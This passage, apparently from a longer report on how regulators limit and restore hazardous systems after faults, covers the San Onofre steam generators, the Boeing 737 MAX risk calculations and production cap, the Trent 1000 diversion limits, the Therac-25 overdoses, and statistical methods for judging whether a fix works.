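The reactors at San Onofre, on the coast south of Los Angeles, worked differently. Water from the reactor core stayed liquid under high pressure and flowed through thousands of thin U-shaped tubes in large vessels called steam generators. Around the tubes, a separate supply of water boiled into steam that drove the turbine, and the tube walls kept the radioactive water out of that steam.

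On 31 January 2012 a steam generator tube in San Onofre's Unit 3 leaked, and some radioactive material reached the environment. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, reported that the unit's steam generators were replacements that had run for only eleven months (NRDC 2013). Unit 2 was already closed for refuelling. Its replacement steam generators, less than two years old, also had excessive wear, and both reactors stayed shut.

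Tubes in Unit 3 had vibrated so strongly that they rubbed against their neighbours. Engineers call the mechanism fluid-elastic instability. A tube that moves changes the flow around it, and the changed flow pushes back on the tube. At low speeds, friction and the surrounding fluid absorb the energy and the motion dies away. Above a critical speed, the flow feeds in more energy than the tube can lose, and the vibration grows until something stops it. A standard formula gives that speed as

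critical speed = K × f × √(m × δ / ρ)

where f is the tube's natural frequency, m is its mass per unit of length, δ measures how quickly its vibration dies away, ρ is the density of the fluid, and K is a constant found by experiment. A loosely held tube has a lower f, so it becomes unstable at a lower speed. Drier steam makes the problem worse because it moves faster and damps the tubes less.

Southern California Edison, which ran the plant, wanted to restart Unit 2 at 70% power to keep the flow around the tubes below that speed. The reactor would make less steam, so the mixture around the tubes would move more slowly and contain more water. Edison argued that this would remove the conditions that had caused the instability. It had also plugged worn tubes to take them out of service. In October 2012 it proposed to run the reactor for about five months, then shut it down and inspect the tubes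 again.

The argument had a sound basis in physics. Because the instability begins at a threshold, a moderate cut in power could eliminate it, whereas many other hazards only decline gradually. But the threshold depended on how firmly the supports held each tube. The tubes in Unit 3 had moved in the plane of their bends, a direction in which the flat bars between them gave little resistance. If the bars in Unit 2 held the tubes more loosely than Edison assumed, the threshold would be lower, and running at 70% power might not leave enough margin.

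Critics objected that reduced power would leave the supports unrepaired. Below the critical speed, ordinary turbulence could still make the tubes rub against their supports, and some tubes had already lost metal. Thinner tubes would also be more likely to burst in an accident that suddenly raised the pressure difference across their walls. The environmental groups Friends of the Earth and NRDC opposed the plan in *FoE NRDC Comments on Proposed NSHC Det for LAR 263* (2013), drawing on analyses by four experts.

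Edison could have answered part of this question with a five-month trial. If the tubes had shown little new wear, that would have been good evidence that they could survive a similar period at 70% power, but not that they could survive at full power. To gather this evidence, Edison would have had to run the reactor near people's homes before anyone knew whether the tubes would hold.

### Did the lower power need its own approval?

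Reactors routinely run below full power, and the NRC at first dealt with San Onofre without changing its licence. In March 2012 it sent Edison a confirmatory action letter listing the steps the company would take before restarting. Friends of the Earth argued that this process was in effect a licence amendment, according to the NRC's *The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's Decision* (2013). This mattered because the Atomic Energy Act gives the public a chance to request a hearing on an amendment. Friends of the Earth also argued that running at 70% power itself required a licence amendment, under the federal rule on what changes a plant may make and what tests it may run without the NRC's prior approval.

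The programme for managing the steam generators in Edison's licence referred to the "full range of normal operating conditions", which ordinarily includes full power. In April 2013 Edison applied for an amendment that would limit Unit 2 to 70% power, or 2,406.6 megawatts of heat, for one fuel cycle and redefine the full range as anything up to 70%, according to NRC (2013). The amendment would therefore have lowered the standard that the tubes had to meet as well as the power.

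Edison wanted to restart by 1 June to help meet summer demand. The NRC's preliminary view was that running at 70% power would not increase the risk of an accident, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2013). If the agency confirmed that view, it could issue the amendment first and hold any hearing afterwards. Nuclear Engineering International (2013) reported that the NRC had indicated it would do so.

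On 13 May 2013 a licensing board of three administrative judges, independent of the NRC's staff, ruled partly in favour of Friends of the Earth. The board decided that the process for restarting Unit 2 was effectively a licence amendment proceeding and that opponents should have the opportunity to challenge Edison's answer at a hearing before the restart, according to the NRC's *ASLB* (2013). It did not decide whether the reactor would be safe at 70% power.

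On 7 June, the last day for an appeal, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently, so the tubes were never tested at 70% power. It cited continuing uncertainty about when or whether the reactors could return to service. The hearing was only one source of delay, since the NRC's staff still had to finish their inspections and two technical reviews, according to the NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*. After the announcement, the staff asked the agency's commissioners to cancel the ruling as moot, in the *NRC Staff's Motion to Vacate the Licensing Board's Full Initial Decision, LBP-13-07* (2013).

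### A record or a calculation

Exelon chose its reduced level because both reactors had run at up to 2,511 megawatts for decades. The original licence also covered that power, so the company could apply the cap quickly, before it understood why the dryers were cracking. But that operating record came from reactors with sound dryers and valves, so it was weaker evidence of how a reactor would run with a cracked dryer, or with a valve that crews had rebuilt two weeks earlier.

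Edison had no comparable record of running damaged steam generators at 70%, so it based its case on a calculation, as CERN had for its energy limit. Edison needed to know how firmly many supports gripped their tubes, and an error in that estimate would have changed the safe power level. Its proposed limit therefore depended more heavily on identifying the cause correctly, which gave outsiders a stronger reason to examine it before the restart.

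Requiring approval for every reduced level could delay urgent reductions. In June 2002 Exelon cut power on the day that moisture reached 0.74%, and waiting for a hearing would have kept the reactor at the more damaging level for longer. A sensible rule would let an operator reduce power at once, but require a separate review before the operator restarts a damaged system or relies on the reduced level for months. At San Onofre both reactors were already shut down, so a hearing would have delayed electricity and income without prolonging dangerous operation.

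## The Boeing 737 MAX: flying on, grounding and a limit on production

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in 2017. On 29 October 2018, a fault led to the crash of a MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air, minutes after it left Jakarta. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft in the United States, ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for handling the fault and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software behind it. On 10 March 2019, the same fault led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, and three days later the FAA grounded the fleet. The two crashes killed 346 people. Between the crashes, the FAA never limited how much, where or when the MAX could fly. It did impose intermediate limits in response to two other Boeing problems, cracking engine blades on the 787 in 2018 and poor quality control in the MAX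 factory in 2024.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is flying nose-high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It acts when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is too high.

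A sensor on each side of the nose measures that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching sides from one flight to the next, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could bring it back up with switches on the control column, but MCAS would read the same false angle and push again. They could end the cycle by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor if they recognised what was happening. On the Lion Air flight, the same bad sensor also set off a stall warning and caused false airspeed and altitude readings.

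Such sensors were known to be fragile. The committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds damaged them on US aircraft. The version of MCAS on Boeing's KC-46 tanker for the US Air Force used two sensors.

Some of Boeing's engineers had seen the danger. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had considered repeated activation and decided against a redesign because they believed the crew could manage it. The design's safety therefore depended on pilots responding correctly and quickly.

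### The directive and the risk calculation

On 7 November 2018 the FAA sent operators *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018), which warned that one falsely high reading could cause repeated nose-down commands, a large loss of altitude and possibly a crash. It required airlines to revise the flight manual to give crews a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. But according to FlightGlobal (2019), the order did not mention MCAS, so pilots were told how to respond but not which system was pushing the nose down.

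The FAA then estimated how many more crashes the fault would cause if Boeing never fixed it, using its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Staff completed the estimate on 3 December, and an internal review board considered it on 11 December.

| Quantity | Figure in the FAA's calculation |
|---|---|
| Aircraft expected to fly over the life of the programme | 4,800 |
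| Lifetime | about 30 years |
| Crews who would fail to respond correctly | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths on the ground for every 100 on board | 5 |
| Fatal accidents without a fix | 15.4 |
| Deaths without a fix | 2,921 |

The House committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. The prediction accounted for the emergency directive, since the 1% was the share of crews expected to fail despite it.

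In simplified form, the calculation is

expected accidents = amount of flying × rate of false sensor readings × share of crews who fail to respond

The last term has as much influence on the answer as the other two, and it was the hardest to measure. If one crew in ten had failed, the same calculation would have predicted 154 accidents.

The predicted 15.4 accidents were 770 times the FAA's guidance value of 0.02, which appears on a form reproduced by the House Transportation Committee (2020). A result above that value requires at least a directive, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft once it had the prediction.

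However, the forecast of 15.4 accidents covered decades of flying without a fix, and the FAA expected Boeing to have one by July 2019. FAA administrator Steve Dickson, who took office after the crashes, said the calculation was meant to help decide how quickly to require the fix. The risk over those few months looks much smaller. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, 15.4 accidents amount to one for every 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying from December to July would fly about 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 2.5%. At about 190 deaths per accident, as in the FAA's forecast, the expected toll for the period would be about five deaths.

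Accepting even that much risk is questionable, but the figure helps explain why officials let the aircraft keep flying after seeing a forecast of 15 crashes. The figure also depended heavily on the pilots. If one crew in ten had failed, the chance of a crash before July would have been nearly 25%.

### Where the pilot assumption came from

The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 could follow its directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). But a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators in December 2019 that he was unaware of this test.

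Neither one slow response in a simulator nor the judgement behind the 1% could establish a failure rate. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer who had carried out several such assessments (though not this one), told The Columbian that he had once asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond badly to a particular failure. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable estimate.

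An expert panel later reviewed the FAA's risk assessment method at Congress's request, but FAA managers declined to discuss the December 2018 calculation with the panel. In *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (National Academies, 2022), the panel found that the FAA's handbook gave no explicit guidance on how to treat uncertainty in the results when making decisions. It recommended independent peer review, at least for serious incidents, and suggested the methods of the US nuclear regulator as a model. Calculating the risk for several pilot failure rates would have shown the FAA's review board that the case for continued flying depended on a guess about that rate.

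Bahrami defended relying on crews, arguing that pilots are part of the system and that regulators count on them in many other emergencies. Dickson testified that the FAA did not know the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. But in later written answers, he said the FAA knew that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and had decided on a design change by the time it issued the directive. The FAA therefore knew enough to identify the dangerous part before the year-long accident investigation ended.

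### The second crash and the grounding

Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the old software. Between the two crashes, it added nearly 150 MAXs to the fleet, which grew by roughly 60% to 387.

Based on the December figures, the chance of another crash in the four and a half months between the accidents was about 1%. The second crash did not by itself prove the estimate wrong, but two similar crashes in under five months were much more likely if crews failed far more often than 1 time in 100.

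An FAA engineer drafted a new risk analysis on 12 March 2019. It put the fleet's risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, and an FAA official noted that it implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, a Reuters report on a review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The December figures would have implied a chance of about 0.7% for 387 aircraft over the same period. The new estimate was more than 30 times higher, although the aircraft and its software had not changed.

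The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, after China and other countries had already done so. It told FlightGlobal that a risk analysis completed on 12 March had supported the decision, but the inspector general found that an engineer's analysis of that date was never completed. The inspector general also concluded that the FAA had waited for more detailed data instead of overruling its staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The FAA had no clear procedure for deciding whether to ground a fleet, and the inspector general recommended that it document how it makes such decisions, as HSToday reported.

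### What the FAA required before the MAX could return

The FAA kept the MAX grounded in the United States for 20 months. The *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists seven safety issues that the changes had to resolve. Three concerned MCAS: its reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser. The redesigned software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. The other four concerned crew response, a warning that the two sensors disagree, other ways the stabiliser could run away, and maintenance.

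FAA pilots flew the modified MAX in certification tests in the summer of 2020. In August the agency published its proposed requirements in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), and the final order followed in November. FAA (2020) required airlines to install new flight-control and display software, revise the flight manual, reroute some of the stabiliser's wiring, test the angle-of-attack sensors and make a readiness flight with each aircraft. The agency also required simulator training for crews.

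The list covered much more than the cause of the two crashes. The wiring, for instance, had played no part in them, but a fault in it could also have moved the stabiliser. CERN had similarly dealt with joints in the Large Hadron Collider that were dangerous but had not yet failed.

The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced part of the verification, the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. This was a serious problem because the FAA had previously misjudged those reaction times. Reaction times mattered less after the software changes, since the new MCAS could no longer push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading.

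European and Canadian regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves rather than simply accepting the FAA's approval, and cleared it in January 2021 with some additional requirements. China did not let the MAX resume flying until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. An airline needed approval from each authority whose airspace it used, so a mistaken FAA decision would not automatically have returned the aircraft to service everywhere.

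### Why no partial limit suited this fault

A cap has to restrict something that drives the hazard, and with MCAS there was no obvious thing to restrict. A bird strike or a faulty repair could cause a false sensor reading on any flight, and MCAS could act on it during the climb after take-off, as soon as the pilots had retracted the flaps. Limiting the MAX to short routes, low altitudes or good weather would not have removed the hazard, because every flight would still have included that climb.

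A ban on deliveries would have been simple, and the FAA could have imposed it without taking any aircraft out of service. It would have held the fleet at its October size of about 240, which would have reduced total flying between the two crashes by only about a quarter. The expected number of crashes would have fallen in the same proportion.

Switching MCAS off would have left the MAX with handling that the FAA had not approved, because Boeing had used MCAS to help the aircraft meet certification rules on its behaviour near a stall. The other options were to check every sensor or to let only specially trained crews fly the aircraft. A check could have caught a sensor that was already faulty, but it could not have prevented damage from a later bird strike. Special training might have helped more, although nobody had good data on how much.

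The eventual fix included a limit on how often and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. This addressed the hazard directly, but Boeing had to redesign the software to impose the limit, and the FAA had to verify the redesign. Until then, airlines could either fly the aircraft with the fault or leave it on the ground.

### The Trent 1000: keeping closer to an airport

In April 2018, six months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA limited how far from an airport Boeing 787s could fly if they had Package C versions of the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engine. It did so because several of these engines had failed and inspections had found cracked blades in others, according to AirlineRatings' *FAA moves on Rolls-Royce Trent engine troubles*.

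Rolls-Royce knew the cause. At high thrust, and at certain temperatures and altitudes, air flowing through the engine made a row of compressor blades vibrate at their natural frequency (FAA, 2019). The vibration gradually fatigued the metal, much as pressure waves had cracked the steam dryers at Quad Cities.

A 787 can fly safely on one of its two engines, but the remaining engine then has to produce more thrust. That was the very condition that damaged the blades. A long diversion would therefore make the second engine much more likely to fail, especially if it already had cracks, according to an FAA statement quoted in World of Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns*. The risk is roughly

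chance of losing both engines = chance that one fails × hazard rate of the other at high thrust × length of the diversion

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) reduced how far affected 787s could fly from a suitable airport. The limit had been up to 330 minutes, measured at the speed of a 787 on one engine. The new limit was 140 minutes, according to Australian Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns* (2018). This cut the longest permitted diversion by 58%. Because fatigue accumulates, the risk probably fell by more than that on the longest routes.

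The distance limit did nothing to stop the first engine from failing. To reduce that risk, the European regulator ordered more frequent blade inspections. Airlines lost some of their most remote routes, particularly across the Pacific, but could fly the same aircraft elsewhere. The limit made no difference to the risk for passengers on routes that had always stayed near airports.

The FAA did not get every detail right at first, even though the mechanism was well understood. Nine days after publishing the directive, it published a second because Boeing had updated the figures that set out the limits. FAA (2018) judged that aircraft could safely keep flying under the earlier limits until the new ones took effect. The FAA could correct a distance in a flight manual quickly, and a small error in it would have raised the risk somewhat without removing the protection. By contrast, when the assumption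 about pilots proved wrong on the MAX, nothing else was left to stop the aircraft from crashing.

### Thirty-eight aircraft a month

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the plug in place. The FAA grounded similar aircraft within hours. After reviewing data from 40 inspections, it approved detailed inspection and maintenance instructions. Airlines could return each aircraft to service once they had followed the instructions.

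Those checks could find loose or missing parts around the plugs, but not any other defects from Boeing's factory. For that reason, the FAA also refused to let Boeing increase MAX production or open new production lines. FAA administrator Mike Whitaker said these restrictions would stay until the agency was satisfied that Boeing had resolved the quality-control problems. The limit was 38 aircraft a month, whereas Boeing had briefly built more than 50 a month before the 2019 grounding, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*.

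The cap applied to the production process that created the defects, and finished aircraft could still fly. It could reduce harm by limiting the number of new aircraft that might be defective, and by setting a steadier pace that gave workers and inspectors more time to do each job properly. The benefit of a steadier pace is less certain than that of lowering the current in a magnet, because a slower line does not by itself fix a poor inspection system. The FAA therefore tied the cap to changes in how Boeing worked.

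The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to draw up a plan to fix its quality problems, according to the agency's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. The plan had to address the findings of an FAA audit and of an expert panel that had examined Boeing's safety culture. Boeing's leaders presented it at a three-hour meeting on 30 May 2024 (FAA, 2024). Even after receiving the plan, the FAA kept Boeing at 38 aircraft a month for almost 17 months, then allowed 42 in October 2025.

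Whitaker's condition had no numerical threshold, so the decision depended on the judgement of the FAA's inspectors. In October 2024, with the cap still in force, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* concluded that those processes were not effective. The same weaknesses may also have made it hard for the FAA to tell when defects had become rare.

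The requirements for the next rise are clearer. Boeing first tested its production system at 47 aircraft a month, which gave the FAA evidence about the higher rate itself. FAA inspectors then examined the production lines, and in May 2026 Boeing completed what its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called a "capstone review". Ortberg has said that further increases will come in steps of five, about six months apart, which leaves some time for problems to appear at each rate.

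Reports differ on whether the cap still existed after October 2025. AviationPros wrote that the FAA lifted it that month, but The Spokesman-Review described production in May 2026 as still capped at 42. Either way, Boeing went through an FAA review before it raised production to 47.

The production cap cost Boeing money every month, whereas riders bore much of the burden of Boston's slow zones. At the end of April 2026 Boeing had unfilled orders for more than 6,200 aircraft, and it needed higher output to pay down its debt. It therefore had a strong incentive to fix the problem, but also to persuade the FAA to ease the cap too early.

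By September 2026 slow wing production had become a bigger obstacle for Boeing than the FAA's limit. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that, because of it, Boeing was taking longer than planned to settle at 47 aircraft a month. In October Ortberg was aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

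## How much evidence shows that a fix works

The FAA didn't specify how rare defects had to become before Boeing could build more aircraft, but such figures can mislead. In September 1985 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, told hospitals that its latest changes had improved the machine's hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Over the next seven months the machine gave massive overdoses to three more patients, two of whom died.

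### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one it used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode, and if the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could be exposed to a dangerously concentrated beam. The machine's predecessor, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The Therac-25 left much of this protection to software (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

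On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and tried four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single dose.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected one of the three small switches that sensed the turntable's position, and while testing this theory they found weaknesses in the design. They changed the system so that the computer could still read the position if one switch failed, and added a software check that the turntable was moving properly.

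Until the changes were ready, AECL placed mild restrictions on US hospitals. Operators had to check the equipment's position by eye before each treatment, and stop if a certain error message appeared with an incorrect dose. After the changes, AECL told hospitals to return to normal operation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had audited the changes, but nobody had shown that a switch had caused the overdose, and AECL told the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

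In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip after treatment with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The staff considered whether her chemotherapy or her heating pad had caused it. Leveson and Turner report that the staff didn't believe the machine had overdosed her because its manufacturer, AECL, had just claimed such a large improvement in safety. AECL's claim made it harder for the staff to recognise evidence that the claim was wrong.

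Two more overdoses followed in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, and both patients died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. If an operator corrected a prescription quickly, part of the software could miss the change and set up the machine inconsistently. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well.

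AECL's figure was implausible even before these accidents, because the company was unsure of the cause. The share of the hazard that one should expect to remain after a fix is

chance of a wrong diagnosis + chance of a right diagnosis × share of the hazard that the fix leaves

If a fix for the wrong cause does nothing, engineers who are 90% sure of the cause should expect a tenth of the hazard to remain, even if their fix completely removes the cause they identified. To justify claiming a 100,000-fold improvement, AECL needed to be more than 99.999% sure that it had identified the faulty part.

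### The rule of three

An operator who is unsure of the cause can still watch whether the failure comes back. Suppose that each run of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

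n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first serious accident. If each patient counts as one trial, that record could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of one massive overdose per 170 patients.

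The rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the runs resemble future use, and that someone notices every failure. The last assumption did not hold for the Therac-25. In June 1985, seven weeks before the Hamilton accident, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, suffered a severe radiation burn. The hospital and AECL refused to believe that the machine could have caused it, so a count of treatments without a failure that autumn would have included hers.

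Suppose a fault has appeared once in 10,000 runs, and the developer wants to show that a fix has made it at least ten times rarer. The target is one failure in 100,000 runs, so 3/n must equal 1/100,000, and the developer would need n = 300,000 clean runs. Just showing that the fault has not become more common would take 30,000.

One failure is also a poor measure of the failure rate before the fix. A single failure in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true rate between about one in 1,800 and one in 400,000. If the true rate was near one in 400,000, the system could easily complete 300,000 runs without a failure even if nothing had been fixed.

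Shorter tests are more likely to pass fixes that don't work. If a fault occurs in one in 10,000 runs, a fix that does nothing has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 runs without a failure. But a longer test of 300,000 runs rejects many good fixes. A fix that makes the fault ten times rarer has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, a fix must make the fault about 285 times rarer.

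A cap on use slows the test. If the system normally makes 10,000 runs a day, 300,000 runs take 30 days, but at a tenth of normal use they take 300 days. If the fix does nothing, the system will still fail about once in every 10,000 runs.

A cap on use reduces the number of failures that happen before people notice the first one. If noticing takes a week, a worthless fix will allow an average of seven more failures at full use, but only 0.7 under the cap. If people notice failures immediately, the cap does little except delay the next one. It helps much more with a fault like the Therac-25's, which doctors sometimes took months to recognise.

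### From reduced load to full load

Some caps limit how hard a system works, as CERN's did, instead of how often it runs. Clean running then gives a bound on the hazard at the reduced load. To say anything about full load, engineers need a model of how load affects the hazard. A simple one is

hazard rate = constant × load<sup>k</sup>

where k describes how steeply the hazard rises. After 300,000 clean runs at half load, the bound at that load is one failure in 100,000 runs. At full load, the bound is 2<sup>k</sup> times higher:

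| k | Upper bound at full load |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 12 | 1 in 24 |

The last row is realistic for some machines. CERN's engineers estimated that going from 3.5 to 4 TeV would raise the risk fivefold, which corresponds to a k of about 12. The hazard at San Onofre had a threshold, so no single value of k would have described it.

Engineers can't estimate k from a clean record at one load. They have to get it from physics, laboratory tests, or warning signs they can measure at several loads before anything breaks. At Quad Cities, for example, they could compare the pressure waves in the steam pipes at the old and new power levels.

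Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a machine part often breaks under too much of some identifiable stress, but a program fails when it meets a particular combination of events. They added that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of a program's surroundings, so a good record in one setting usually could not be used to predict how the program would perform in another.

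The Tyler fault depended on how quickly the operator edited a prescription, so a clinic with slow typists could have treated patients for years without an accident. Capping the number of patients or the beam's energy would have left the fault just as likely in any electron treatment where the operator made a quick correction.

A partial remedy is to keep separate records for different conditions. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components, assigns a failure probability to each kind of situation. An assessor can then calculate

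overall failure rate = sum of (share of use in each situation × failure rate in that situation)

If full operation only changes how often each situation arises, the assessor can recalculate the overall failure rate from the rates recorded under the cap. This doesn't work for situations that never arose under the cap, because there is no record from which to estimate their failure rates.

### When the target is beyond testing

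The failure-free running time needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

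This assumes that the chance of failure is the same for every input and that testing runs at the speed of real operation. A system that receives few inputs may take less time to test. If it handles one input a day in service, but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard takes about 1.3 years.

Extrapolating from bugs already fixed does not necessarily save developers time. Reliability-growth models extrapolate by fitting a curve to a program's improvement as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to 0.08% of inputs over six recorded stages of debugging. Even if the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

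The returns from testing diminish because common faults tend to appear first, so programmers fix those first. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and 130th failures. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much total testing.

They also calculated what a perfect record implies for the future. For an observer who has no other information and assumes a constant failure rate, the chance of surviving a further time t after a clean period t<sub>0</sub> is

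chance of no failure = t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

With no other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. The chance is 91% for another 100 hours and 99% for another 10. A failure-free record therefore supports confident predictions only for periods much shorter than the one already observed. A strong prior belief that the system is reliable can raise these figures, but Littlewood and Strigini insist that this belief must have a scientific basis.

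A second safeguard adds less protection if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. Two safeguards that each fail once in a million times would fail together once in a trillion times if their failures were independent. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of the same program processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers working separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

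These results show that testing cannot prove extreme reliability, but it can still support more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The next example had a target of one failure in 1,000 uses, which testers could check in a few thousand trials.

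### How long to test after a failure

A nuclear utility offered to show its regulator that the software for shutting down a reactor would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, meaning situations in which the software has to shut the reactor down. The utility had a simulator that could generate realistic demands, and it needed about 4,600 of them without a failure to be 99% confident. That left open what should happen if the software failed during the test and programmers fixed the fault.

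One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test. The regulator thought this was cautious because it gave no credit for the demands the program had handled successfully before the failure. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that it can be too lenient. An early failure is evidence that the program is poor, and repeating the same test ignores that evidence. If developers may repeat a test as often as they like, even a bad program will eventually pass by luck.

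They propose two alternatives. The first keeps the original goal of 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but counts all the demands and failures so far. The second requires about a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands without a failure. Both start with a test of 4,602 demands, but they respond differently to a failure:

| Demand on which the first test fails | Further clean demands under the failure-rate goal | Further clean demands under the prediction goal |
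|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the failure-rate goal, a program that fails late needs a shorter second test, because its long run without failure still counts as evidence. Under the prediction goal, the next test is always longer than the first. In Littlewood and Wright's model, the expected failure rate after r failures in n demands is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first failure doubles this rate, so the total amount of testing has to roughly double to bring it back down. They prefer the prediction goal for safety-critical systems because users care whether the system will work over some future period.

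Their rules also change the earlier example of a fault seen once in 10,000 runs. The figure of 300,000 clean runs applies if the fixed system is treated as new. If the original failure counts, the failure-rate goal of 95% confidence in a rate below one in 100,000 requires about 464,000 further clean runs. A prediction goal that starts from the same 300,000 requires at least 590,000.

The model assumes that demands are independent, that every failure rate was equally plausible before testing, and that the fix changes nothing. Littlewood and Wright defend giving the fix no credit because the removed fault may have contributed very little to the total failure rate. However, they admit that their rules are not cautious enough about bad fixes, which can introduce a new and worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini had called the possible harm from this "unbounded".

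### Giving a fix partial credit

The statistician Larry Crow, who developed reliability-growth models for the US Army, took a less pessimistic approach. His projection model gives each fix an effectiveness factor, d, which is the share of a fault's failure rate that the fix removes. A perfect fix has a d of 1 and a useless one has a d of 0. The model adds up what remains:

projected failure rate = rate of faults left alone + sum of ((1 − d) × observed rate of each fixed fault) + average d × rate at which new faults are appearing

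The last term accounts for faults that testing has not yet revealed. It includes the average d because faults that happened to appear during the test tend to look more frequent than they are.

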